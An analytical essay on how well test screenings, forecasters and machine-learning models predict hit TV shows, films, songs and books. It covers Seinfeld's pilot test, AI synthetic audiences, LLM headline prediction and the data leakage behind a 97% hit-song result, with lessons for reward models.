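The best-known mistake in pilot testing is NBC's 1989 report on *The Seinfeld Chronicles*, which became *Seinfeld*. According to Battaglio's TV Guide article *The Research Memo That Almost Killed Seinfeld*, NBC at the time typically recruited 400 households by telephone, showed them a pilot on an unused cable channel and called them for their reactions. The report on *Seinfeld* found that no part of the audience was eager to watch the show again. Viewers disliked the supporting characters and weren't sure whether Jerry worked as a comedian. One complained that "you can't get too excited about going to the Laundromat".

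NBC rated the *Seinfeld* pilot's performance "weak", the same rating it gave a large majority of its pilots. But the detailed results were worse than the rating suggested, and one veteran executive remembered them as "a weak weak".

NBC left the show off its fall schedule and aired the pilot in July 1989, when it came second in its time slot. Rick Ludwin, the executive who had developed it, gave up a Bob Hope special to pay for four more episodes. The series returned in May 1990 and took another three years to reach the top five. The test may therefore have measured viewers' first reaction fairly well but failed to predict how much they would come to like the show. Preston Beckman, who ran NBC's ratings research at the time, says that shows that tested poorly often got on the air but very rarely became big hits.

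### How an informative test can miss half the hits

A test could be useful and still produce stories like this one. Suppose, for example, that a network tests 100 pilots, of which 20 would succeed if aired. The test rates half of those 20 "weak," along with 85% of the other 80.

| Test result | Hits | Failures | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10 | 68 | 13% |
| Moderate or strong | 10 | 12 | 45% |
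| All pilots | 20 | 80 | 20% |

A pilot that avoids a "weak" rating is about three and a half times as likely to succeed as one that gets it. If the network has room for 22 new shows, it would get four or five hits by choosing pilots at random. By choosing the 22 that tested best, it would get ten hits but turn down ten others.

Accuracy alone understates the test's value. If "weak" counts as a prediction of failure, the test is right about 78 pilots out of 100, while predicting that every show would fail would be right about 80. The test's AUC is about 0.68 if ties count as half, which is well above guessing (0.5) but far from reliable.

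Famous misses can't show how accurate a test is, because they all come from one cell of the table, the ten hits that tested weak. If the ratings were random and 78% of all pilots were rated weak, about 16 hits would have tested weak instead of ten. Either number would supply plenty of anecdotes. Researchers also need to count the failures that tested weak, which the anecdotes leave out, to tell a useful test from a worthless one.

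They also need to know what would have happened to the pilots that never aired. Suppose the network airs the 22 better-testing pilots and a random eight of the weak ones. It would expect about 11 hits, only one of them from a weak-testing pilot, so the test would appear to miss 9% of hits when it really misses half. The bias can also make the test look less accurate than it is. If executives air a weak-testing pilot only when they have another reason to believe in it, as Ludwin did, the ones that reach the public will be better than most weak-testing pilots. Networks may also give better time slots to shows that tested well, which would help the forecasts come true.

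Changes made after a test also make its forecast hard to check. Preview audiences for *Fatal Attraction* disliked an ending in which Glenn Close's character killed herself and framed Michael Douglas's character for murder. The studio filmed a new ending, and the film became a hit. Its success doesn't show that the preview audiences were right, because the public never got to choose between the endings.

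According to Brooks, many stories of shows that tested badly and then succeeded leave out the changes producers made after the test. Test viewers of *Hill Street Blues*, an influential police drama of the 1980s, said they wouldn't watch it, but they liked some of the characters, and the producers made significant changes before the premiere. The game show *Wheel of Fortune* also tested poorly, but the version that aired combined the best parts of two pilots. If a bad result leads producers to fix a show and the show then succeeds, the test has helped them, even though its forecast looks wrong.

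### The record in television

In 1991 Brooks put the success rate of new television programs at around 25% in most seasons. He cites a study at one network in which pilots that tested strong were more than twice as likely to succeed as those that tested moderate, and moderate ones succeeded more often than weak ones. This resembles the pattern in the invented example. But Brooks gives no counts, and as a network's head of research he had reason to defend testing. Unless the network aired shows regardless of their test results, the study also can't have removed the effects of unaired pilots and later changes.

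Older claims are harder to interpret. Television Digest (1959) reported on TV-Q, a service that measured how much viewers liked network programs. TV-Q had correctly predicted eight hits, including *Leave It to Beaver* and *Maverick*, and wrongly favored two others. The examples seem to have come from people at the service, and eight successes are hard to judge without knowing how many shows it rated. The magazine also reported that most advertising agencies could get within 75% accuracy in predicting a program's audience. This could mean that they were right about three shows in four or that they typically missed audience size by a quarter.

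*The unpredictable audience* (2001) examined how well advertising forecasters predicted each new fall program's share of the audience. Advertisers spent money based on these predictions, which had historically been very inaccurate and had become less accurate over time. The errors were smaller when an established show aired just before or after the new one. Some viewers probably leave the television on after a show they like, so part of what forecasters can predict about a new program's audience doesn't depend on the program itself. These were forecasts of audience size rather than pilot ratings, and a test could still rank pilots well even if nobody could predict how many people would watch each one.

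### Forecasting attendance from a three-hour test

To predict ticket sales from ratings, a forecaster must also estimate how many people will hear about a film, decide to see it and recommend it. *MOVIEMOD* (Eliashberg, Jonker and Sawhney, 2000) models these steps. In the model, each potential viewer is at any time undecided, considering the film, rejecting it, spreading good or bad word about it, or no longer talking about it. Advertising moves people out of the undecided state, and those who have seen the film influence those who haven't.

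Most of the numbers come from a three-hour session. Participants describe their moviegoing habits, see the film's advertising, watch the film, rate it and say whether they would recommend it. One question asks how many weeks they usually keep talking about a film. If 30% choose an answer that the researchers count as half a week, 30% choose 2.5 weeks, 25% choose 4.5 weeks and 15% choose 7 weeks, word of mouth lasts this long on average:

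0.30 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 4.5 + 0.15 × 7 = 3.1 weeks

The researchers also ask which of about 30 recent films each participant has seen. They compare the answers with those films' national attendance to estimate how many tickets each percentage point of the sample represents. The participants' past choices explained 94% of the variation in how well films had done in the United States and 77% in the Netherlands.

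The two published forecasts were within 4% of the actual results. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a forecast based on a sample of 140 people predicted $69.4 million for *Groundhog Day*, which took $70.8 million in the United States. For *Shadow Conspiracy* in the Netherlands, the model predicted 19,352 visitors and 18,612 came.

Two films are too few to show that the model is usually this accurate. If its errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%, both forecasts would land within 5% only about 2% of the time, so the standard deviation is probably smaller. But even with a standard deviation of 10%, both would land that close only about 15% of the time. The researchers also tested their own model and published after both films had come out.

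The Dutch trial shows more clearly why enjoyment alone doesn't determine attendance. The model predicted 13,170 visitors under the distributor's original advertising plan. The distributor then chose a stronger plan, and the forecast rose by 47%, although the film and the participants' opinions of it hadn't changed. Actual attendance matched the new forecast, but nobody knows how many people would have come under the original plan, so the benefit of the extra advertising is still a prediction.

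### Whose forecasts to trust

Unlike test audiences, who say what they like themselves, professionals try to predict what other people will like. Berg (2016) examined whether circus performers or managers are better at this. In the study, 339 professionals each watched 10 videos of new circus acts and predicted how much an audience would like, share and financially support them (described in Lee, 2016). More than 13,000 people then provided the audience's actual responses.

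Circus performers predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, mainly because managers undervalued unusual acts, but performers overestimated their own acts. INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* adds that performers with many past successes were especially poor judges, and that people from outside the circus beat the managers on one measure of accuracy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, Berg concludes that knowing more about a field is likely to make people worse at predicting whether new ideas will succeed, or at best no better.

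Most of the managers had been performers, so Berg suspected that the job of evaluating had changed how they judged. In a follow-up experiment, he randomly assigned people either to invent product ideas or to describe criteria for evaluating them. Everyone then ranked four other ideas that consumers had already rated. Those who had invented ideas were more likely to rank first the one consumers had rated highest.

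This is a limited warning for anyone who gives an LLM judge a list of criteria. The best of the four ideas was also highly novel, so the experiment favored people who like novelty. If that idea had failed, the people who wrote criteria might have done better. The circus results are stronger on this point because they cover more than 150 acts, including novel ones that failed.

Some people's praise may even be a bad sign. UC Davis' *Can Movie Reviews Predict Box Office Success?* describes a study in which Pantelis Loupos and three co-authors grouped critics by how often the films they praised had flopped. The study used reviews published on Rotten Tomatoes before the films came out. Each positive review from the group with the worst record lowered a film's odds of success by about 37%, while each one from the group with the best record raised them by about 80%.

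Those figures are partly circular, since critics were placed in the worst group for praising flops. A test on 162 films from 2018 and 2019 gives better evidence. A model that treated all praise alike scored 0.56 at picking out the successes, about the same as guessing. A model that used each critic's group scored 0.70. This supports the finding as long as the researchers grouped the critics without using these films, because otherwise data leakage would have raised the score.

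The critics in the worst group may simply like small dramas that open in few theaters. The study counted a film as a success if its opening weekend brought in more than half its production budget. Critics with that taste would praise many "flops" by this definition, even if everyone who saw the films enjoyed them.

The usual training method for reward models treats every rater alike, so a rater who reliably prefers what the audience dislikes cancels out one who shares the audience's taste. If developers recorded who gave each rating, they could reverse the first rater's votes and use both. They would need many past ratings from each person and data on how the audience received the same works.

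### How far the comparison with reward models goes

Choosing between two endings is much closer to a reward model's usual task than forecasting ticket sales is. Both versions of the film have the same stars, advertising and release date, so the studio only has to learn which one people prefer. The producer Judd Apatow uses test screenings this way to find out whether other people laugh at what he and his writers find funny. *Bridesmaids* kept its scene of food poisoning in a dress shop because preview audiences loved it. Even if screenings were very bad at forecasting hits, they could still help with choices like this, and so could a reward model.

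However, a test audience reacts to the new film itself, while a reward model predicts reactions from ratings of other works. Viewers told NBC what confused them about *Seinfeld*, but a model trained on ratings of earlier sitcoms could only have extrapolated from those shows. Accurate forecasts from test screenings are therefore weak evidence that a reward model would succeed. Inaccurate ones are stronger evidence that it would fail, because if several hundred people's reactions to a finished film can't predict some outcome, a model that estimates those reactions from a script probably can't either, unless it has other information.

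Overoptimization is a much greater risk with a reward model than with test screenings, because a developer can score thousands of drafts in a day, while studios test a typical film about three times. Brooks describes a mild form of this problem in television, where pilots with cute dogs and children are said to always test well. A good analyst therefore checks whether the dog alone has raised the score.

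### AI-simulated test audiences

Some companies now sell AI replacements for test audiences. Digiday describes "synthetic audiences" made up of personas, such as an older newspaper reader in Wales, that a client can question. Electric Twin, one of these companies, says British print and broadcast companies use its personas. Publishers can test subscription offers and advertising campaigns on them before launch.

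In the largest independent test of the idea, AI "twins" predicted people's answers poorly. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a twin of each participant by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies, on topics that included storytelling and creativity, and compared the twins' answers with the real people's on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help, and the best setup reached 0.23.

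Errors about individuals could cancel out in a simulated test audience, but the twins' average answer still missed the real average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues equate this with the error from asking about ten people, though a direct comparison of average misses suggests about five. A studio could reduce this error by recruiting more people, but adding twins wouldn't help much because they tend to share the same errors. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so they would make a divisive comedy look less divisive than it is.

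Headline experiments allow a fairer comparison with audience behavior. The news site Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and recorded how many clicked on each. All the headlines reached the public, unlike the two endings of *Fatal Attraction*.

*Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a panel of ten demographic personas on 188 of these experiments, each with a clear winner. The panel's average score identified the winning headline 39% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 42% with GPT-4.1. When the same models answered as a generic reader, with the same number of scores, they were right 55% and 62% of the time. The personas made the forecasts worse. Similarly, describing the audience had barely helped models judge cartoon captions. The panel did better than the generic reader on Reddit post titles, but that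 comparison was less controlled. Both models are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Learning from an audience's actual choices works much better than imagining its members. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) compared the two approaches on 2,892 pairs of Upworthy headlines.

| Method | Pairs in which it chose the headline with more clicks |
|---|---|
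| Qwen3-8B, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier trained on clicks, using only words and word pairs | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on clicks | 86.5% |

Jung and An work for a company, Sigmine, but they fixed the main comparison in advance and tested the models on later headlines than those they were trained on. The pairs were easier than a typical editorial choice because each consisted of the two headlines in an experiment whose click rates differed most clearly. When choosing among all the headlines in an experiment, about four on average, the trained model picked the best one 46% of the time.

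The untrained models' mistakes resemble the difference between what people say and what they do. In one pair, 1.20% of visitors clicked a headline about a woman who says a superhero has a mental illness, and 0.27% clicked one that named Batman and ended with a question. Both Opus 5.5 and the untrained Qwen model chose the less-clicked headline. Qwen generally favored headlines with questions, although questions lowered clicks.

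In Jung and An's tests, training gave a 20-point advantage in predicting likes on short videos, but an untrained model predicted clicks on news articles just as well once it had the reader's history. No text-only model predicted how long people would watch a video much better than chance. Watch time is closer than clicks to what a studio wants to know about a film, and a short text description probably leaves out most of what keeps people watching.

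Tests on films have mostly used titles or descriptions. In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (2025), OpenAI's o3 predicted people's ratings of films with a correlation of 0.34 in one setup and 0.49 in another, apparently because the second also included reviews those people had written. This is far better than the twins did, perhaps because someone's opinions of other films are a better guide to their taste than a personality test. But o3 may also have had information about how popular the films were.

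An AI model's own preferences are a poor substitute for the public's. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models which of two films they preferred. In 66% to 88% of comparisons, the models chose acclaimed but little-seen films over commercial hits that critics had ignored. When Jee and Shaw asked four of the models to recommend a film to a general audience, the new rankings correlated at only about 0.3 with the old ones. A simulated audience's verdict on a film can therefore depend heavily on how the question is phrased. The second set of rankings may be closer to public taste, but nobody compared it with the choices of real moviegoers.

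The cable company Comcast compared AI forecasts with real viewing in *Predicting Movie Hits Before They Happen with LLMs* (Agah, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Meta's Llama models ranked new films by how popular they would become on Comcast's platform. The films came out after the models' training data ended, so the data couldn't have included their results. The largest model put the most popular film first 28% more often than a simpler method that looked for films resembling recent hits. Without information about the cast, crew and awards, it did so 17% less often than the simpler method, even though it still had the plot summary, genre and mood. Its advantage therefore came from the cast, crew and awards information, which can help to forecast how many people will start watching but is of little use for forecasting whether they will enjoy the film.

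## How well hit-prediction models forecast success

Comcast's models needed information about who had made a film to forecast its popularity well. Many researchers have tried to predict success from the work alone, using features such as the sound of a song or the plot of a film. They call the musical version hit song science. Its most widely reported result, an accuracy of 97%, came from a mistake.

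### The 97% study

Merritt, Gaffuri and Zak (2023), in *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning*, tried to identify hits using data from heart sensors worn by 33 listeners, whose average age was 24. The listeners heard 24 songs chosen by a streaming service, of which 13 were hits with over 700,000 streams each and 11 were flops. The service already knew how the songs had performed, so the study classified past releases rather than forecasting the success of new ones.

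A commercial platform converted the heart data into a score called immersion, which is meant to reflect attention and emotion in the brain. The study calls immersion a neural measure, although nobody recorded brain activity. Scientific American's *Can Your Body’s Response to Music Predict Hit Songs?* reports that Zak co-founded the company behind the platform and that the study doesn't explain the conversion in detail. Stefan Koelsch, a neuroscientist at the University of Bergen, told the magazine that the measure needs more validation.

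The participants also rated how much they liked each song from 1 to 10. Among those who hadn't heard the songs before, hits averaged 4.49 and flops 4.48. Merritt and colleagues conclude that stated liking doesn't predict hits. That would be a problem for reward models, because they learn from statements like these.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. With so few songs, the true gap in liking could plausibly be as large as 0.8 standard deviations in either direction. Leaving out people who knew a song may also have removed the listeners most likely to enjoy it. Someone who had never heard "Dance Monkey", which had over 32 million streams, may avoid that kind of music. Among people who knew the songs, liking correlated with streams at 0.54, though hearing a song often may have made them like it more.

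Immersion separated the two groups much better than liking did. Hits averaged 4.17 and flops 4.10, a gap of almost one standard deviation because the songs' scores varied little. A simple regression on immersion and a second measure, based on each song's least immersive moments, correctly identified 69% of the hits and 62% of the flops. That is about 16 of the 24 songs, compared with 13 for calling every song a hit. The researchers seem to have tested the regression on the same songs they fitted it to. Immersion had almost no correlation (0.03) with a song's number of streams.

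Twenty-four songs are too few to train a more complex model, so the researchers used a program to generate 10,000 synthetic songs, each a set of made-up measurements that statistically resembled the real ones. They trained a combination of models on half of these and tested it on the other half, where it was right 97.2% of the time. The combination relied almost entirely on k-nearest neighbors, a method that finds the three training songs most similar to a new one and gives it the label that most of them have.

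### Why the accuracy was an illusion

Researchers at Princeton University traced the 97% to data leakage, an error in which information from the test data reaches the model during training. Merritt and colleagues had generated the synthetic songs before splitting them into training and test sets. There were over 400 synthetic songs for each real one, so both sets contained near-copies of the same originals.

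A model can score very well on such a test without learning anything about hits. Suppose someone labels 24 songs as hits or flops by tossing a coin, makes 400 slightly altered copies of each, and randomly divides the copies into training and test data. For almost any test copy, the three most similar training songs will be copies of the same original, with the same label. The model will therefore be right nearly every time on the test data, but only half the time on a new song labeled the same way.

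The correct order is to set some real songs aside for testing before generating synthetic songs from the rest. When the Princeton researchers corrected the error and used the original data, accuracy was little better than guessing. They could also get 100% accuracy on the synthetic data, which makes sense if either half of that data contains enough information to reconstruct the 24 original songs.

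Merritt and colleagues had run two checks, but neither could have exposed the problem. In one, they repeatedly re-split the synthetic songs, but near-copies still ended up in both the training and test sets. In the other, the model got 23 of the 24 real songs right, but all the training data came from those same songs.

The study's results for the first minute of each song were weaker than its summary suggests. The summary's 82% accuracy is the share of synthetic hits that the model identified. On the 24 real songs, the model was right 66% of the time, the same as the simple regression.

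The researchers had no other songs to test the model on, so *Accurately predicting hit songs using neurophysiology and machine learning* acknowledges that it might have overfitted, or learned quirks of these particular songs. Zak made a similar concession in PsyPost's *Scientists use AI and unconscious brain activity to identify hit songs* (2023), but was confident that the results would replicate. When Scientific American published its article, he hadn't responded to its questions about criticisms of the study. As of March 2026, the journal's page for the paper had no correction notice at the top.

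The Princeton researchers point out that generating extra data before the split also exaggerated the accuracy of models for predicting premature births, and they have found that leakage of various kinds affects hundreds of papers in more than a dozen fields. Even with the mistake corrected here, twenty-four songs are too few to settle whether listeners' physiological responses can help predict a song's success.

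### A larger test that found almost nothing

*Hit Song Science Is Not Yet a Science* (Pachet and Roy, 2008) tested whether models could predict popularity, using a set of 32,978 songs. Trained listeners had described each song with 632 yes-or-no labels for qualities such as genre, mood and instruments. Three of the labels recorded low, medium or high popularity, based on sources such as the charts. Pachet and Roy trained models to predict the labels, including those for popularity, from a song's sound. They also tried to predict popularity from all the other labels.

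The scores in the table run from 0 to 100. A model scores high only if it finds most of the songs with a given label and includes few others.

| Label | Random guessing | Model using Sony's audio features | Model using the other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgic mood | 6 | 48 | Not reported |
| Low popularity | 27 | 35 | 41 |
| Medium popularity | 22 | 34 | 37 |
| High popularity | 3 | 3 | 3 |

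Pachet and Roy conclude that the models practically didn't learn popularity. That is a little harsh for the low and medium labels, where the models beat guessing by 8 to 15 points, but fair for the hits. The failure is more telling because the test was fairly easy in one respect. The researchers split the songs into training and test sets at random, apparently without keeping each artist's songs together, so a model could have done better by recognizing a famous artist's sound.

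The nostalgia result matters more for reward models than the hit result. Nostalgia is also subjective, but people can hear it in the song. A fairly crude model from 2008 learned a good deal about which songs listeners would call nostalgic, although the same methods couldn't identify the songs that sold.

### The 89% chart model

Some later studies report much better results. How much they mean depends on which songs count as non-hits, whether the model has information about fame or past chart performance, and whether the test songs came out after the training songs.

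Zhao, Harvey and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Classification Approaches for Hit Song Prediction*, predicted hits with 89.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.91. They used 3,581 songs from *Billboard*'s Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 2007 and 2017. They counted songs that reached the top ten as hits and the other 3,074 as non-hits, although these were also successful enough to make the Hot 100.

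Only 14% of the songs were hits, so labeling every song a non-hit would have been about 86% accurate. The model's accuracy was 89.1%, three points higher. AUC is a fairer measure because giving every song the same label scores 0.5, and the model's 0.91 is high.

Most of that performance came from information other than the music. One of the most useful features was how many weeks a song had spent on the chart, which nobody can know about an unreleased song. Zhao and colleagues also don't make clear whether they counted only the weeks before a song reached the top ten. If they counted later weeks too, the feature could have revealed which songs were hits, because songs that reach the top ten tend to stay on the chart longer. With audio features alone, the AUC of their five models fell to between 0.53 and 0.63.

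They also ignored release dates when splitting the songs into training and test sets, so a model could be trained on songs from 2016 and tested on songs from 2010. A record company has to judge next year's songs using this year's, and tastes may change in between.

The study also appears to contain a smaller version of the 97% error. To balance the training data, the researchers added about 2,000 artificial hits, made by blending real hits that resembled each other. They then cross-validated the models, apparently on this enlarged set, by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. Using audio alone, the nearest-neighbor model had an AUC of 0.85 in cross-validation but 0.53 on the real songs held out for the final test. The AUC of a logistic regression, which can't memorize individual songs, fell only from 0.65 to 0.60. The 89.1% comes from the final test, which had no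 artificial songs, so this problem didn't inflate it.

### When hits are rare

Even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the songs it picks, because hits are rare. Suppose a model correctly classifies 89% of hits and 89% of non-hits, and a company uses it on 100,000 new songs, of which 100 will be hits. The model would pick 89 of the hits and 10,989 non-hits, so fewer than 1% of its picks would be hits.

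| | Hits | Non-hits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a hit | 89 | 10,989 | 11,078 |
| Model predicts a non-hit | 11 | 88,911 | 88,922 |
| All songs | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only about 0.8% of the songs the model labels as hits become hits. On a test set with equal numbers of hits and non-hits, that figure would be 89%.

The model in this example would still save a great deal of time for someone who has to listen to all the submissions, because it rules out almost nine tenths of the songs and loses only 11 hits. But the company couldn't use it to choose which song to spend its marketing budget on.

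A useful method can also look bad because hits are rare. Merritt and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier brain-scan study that identified only 30% of hits. According to Scientific American, that study also identified 90% of flops, so it predicted success three times as often for hits as for flops.

### What the sound of a song reveals

Predicting hits can be easier or harder depending on which songs serve as the non-hits. Vötter, Mayerl and colleagues list several approaches in *Novel Datasets for Evaluating Song Popularity Prediction Tasks*. One study compared songs from the top five of the British chart with songs that reached only positions 30 to 40. Another compared hits with songs by the same artists that never charted, which largely removes the advantage of fame.

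Vötter and colleagues paired songs from the Hot 100 with the same number of songs drawn at random from a large music database. Using only the sound, their best model distinguished the two groups with 71.5% accuracy. When the task was to predict whether a song had more or fewer plays than the median on the music website Last.fm, the best accuracy was about 66%.

The first comparison may be easier because the two groups differ in more than appeal. A random song in a large database could be an obscure recording that never had a chance of reaching an American chart. The hits came from six decades, and if the other songs came mostly from different years, a model could gain accuracy by detecting when a song was recorded.

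Leaving out the artist's name doesn't fully remove the effect of fame either, since the singer's voice is still in the recording. If ten Taylor Swift songs are in the training data and two are in the test data, a model can learn that songs with a voice like hers get many plays. *Predicting Music Track Popularity by Convolutional Neural Networks on Spotify Features* (2025) guards against this by splitting the data by artist, so the model is tested only on artists who aren't in the training data. But its data also include each artist's popularity and number of followers, so a good result could still come largely from fame.

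Individual acoustic features seem to predict a song's popularity poorly. Scientific American reports that Hoda Khalil, a data scientist at Carleton University, and her colleagues analyzed more than 600,000 songs and found no significant correlations between various acoustic features and popularity. In a sample that large, even a tiny correlation would normally be statistically significant. Models that combine many features do better, as the results of Vötter and colleagues show.

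### Films and books

De Vany and Walls found that stars and budgets shifted a film's chances of success. Merritt and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that predicting hit films has been no better than a coin flip, even with information about the director, stars and budget. A coin flip is also a poor standard when far fewer than half of films are hits.

Jehoshua Eliashberg, who helped create MOVIEMOD, tried to forecast films' return on investment from the story alone. In *From Story Line to Box Office* (2007), he, Sam Hui and John Zhang used detailed plot summaries as a substitute for scripts. In a test on films left out of training, choosing films by the model's forecasts would have improved a studio's returns. But every film in the data had been made and released, so the model wasn't tested on the scripts that studios reject, which are the majority. People had also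 written the summaries after seeing the finished films, so the text may have contained information that a script wouldn't.

Epagogix, a British company, sells box-office forecasts based on scripts. The best-known evidence for its method is a trial that Malcolm Gladwell described in *The Formula*, a 2006 article in *The New Yorker*. A studio asked for forecasts of nine unreleased films, and the company correctly predicted whether six of them would make or lose money. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 25% of the time. One forecast was reportedly within about $1 million of the film's revenue, but others were far off. The trial is weaker evidence than the published study because outsiders can't check which films it included.

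Vikas Ashok, Song Feng and Yejin Choi reported in *Success with Style* (2013) that writing style could separate successful novels from less successful ones with up to 84% accuracy. They measured success mainly by downloads from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books. Many people download a classic because it is famous or because a teacher assigned it, so download counts may be a poor guide to how a new novel by an unknown writer would sell.

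In *The Bestseller Code* (2016), a book for general readers, Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers claimed that their model could recognize *New York Times* bestsellers about 80% of the time. Their claim is harder to check than one made in a scientific paper with public data. Even if the model were right about 80% of bestsellers and 80% of other novels, it would be hard for a publisher to rely on. If one novel in 200 became a bestseller, only about 2% of the novels the model picked would do so.

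### Songs without famous artists

AI-generated music lets researchers study popularity with much less influence from fame. *APEX* (Husain and Herremans, 2026) trained a model on 211,000 songs from Suno and Udio, two services that generate songs on request. Few of these songs have a known performer or record company behind them. On about 25,000 other songs, the model's predictions correlated with streams at about 0.35 and with likes at about 0.42. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the model would put two songs in the right order about 61% of the time for streams and 64% for likes.

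Vötter and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.37, between their best model's predictions and Last.fm plays for 73,482 mostly commercial songs. Recognizing famous voices may therefore not explain most of what models learn from sound, although the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Fame probably still has some influence on the popularity of the AI songs. People who post songs on these services can gain followers, and Husain and Herremans don't report keeping each person's songs together when they divided the data. They left out songs from the final two weeks because those had little time to gain listeners, but they didn't test the model on songs newer than the ones it was trained on.

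They also tested whether judgments of quality help to predict popularity. Another model, trained on experts' ratings, scored every song for qualities such as memorability and musicality. Training the popularity model to predict these scores too didn't improve its popularity forecasts. But the predicted quality scores did help to forecast which of two songs people would choose on Music Arena, where they hear both. This fits the idea that reward models are better suited to predicting what people prefer after listening than what they will come across and play. The evidence is indirect, because the popularity model may already have learned the relevant qualities from the audio.

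### K-pop videos

In *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), general-purpose AI models compared music videos by the same K-pop group without sound, titles or view counts. The researchers combined the choices of 28 versions of these models into one ranking for each group. For three groups, they then compared the ranking with each video's YouTube view count about a week after release, which they recovered from archived web pages.

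| Group | Videos | Correlation with views |
|---|---|---|
| aespa | 19 | 0.66 |
| TWICE | 26 | 0.41 |
| IVE | 19 | 0.36 |

Comparing videos by the same group helps limit the effect of fame, and all three correlations are at least as high as the 0.35 for streams of AI songs. But the samples are tiny. Only the aespa result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three groups, and the true correlation for aespa could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.85.

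A group's fame also changes over time. If aespa gained fans and spent more on each new video, later videos would have both more views and a more polished look, and the models could match the view counts by detecting polish alone, not what fans enjoy. The models may also have recognized some videos from their training data. The instructions named the group and told the models not to guess the titles, but a model trained on text about a famous video might still have favored it. Videos released after the models were trained would be a cleaner test.

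The AI models' rankings of the songs agreed much less. Even the rankings from the two audio models that agreed most correlated at only 0.53 on average, and some pairs showed no agreement. The researchers didn't compare the song rankings with views, so the study provides no evidence that these models can predict from the audio which song will be popular.

### What is left without fame and leakage

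The results that depend least on fame, chart history and leakage are all modest.

| What the model had to predict from sound alone | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten songs against other Hot 100 songs (Zhao and colleagues) | AUC of 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.5 |
| Hot 100 songs against random songs (Vötter and colleagues) | 71.5% accuracy | 50% |
| More or fewer Last.fm plays than the median (Vötter and colleagues) | About 66% accuracy | 50% |
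| Which of two AI songs has more streams (estimated from Husain and Herremans) | About 61% accuracy | 50% |

None of these tests used only songs released after the training songs, and none clearly kept the same artists or creators from appearing in both the training and test sets, so forecasts for new songs by new artists would probably be worse. But success depends partly on luck, as Music Lab showed, so even a perfect measure of a song's appeal would not predict it perfectly.

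A weak forecast can still help someone who has many songs to choose from. Suppose a model's predictions correlate with streams at 0.35, and a company listens only to the tenth of new songs that the model ranks highest. If both measures follow a bell curve, the company will hear about 35% of the songs that end up in the most-streamed 1%, compared with 10% if it chose at random. It would still miss the other 65%, and about 96 of every 100 songs it listened to would fall short of the top 1%.
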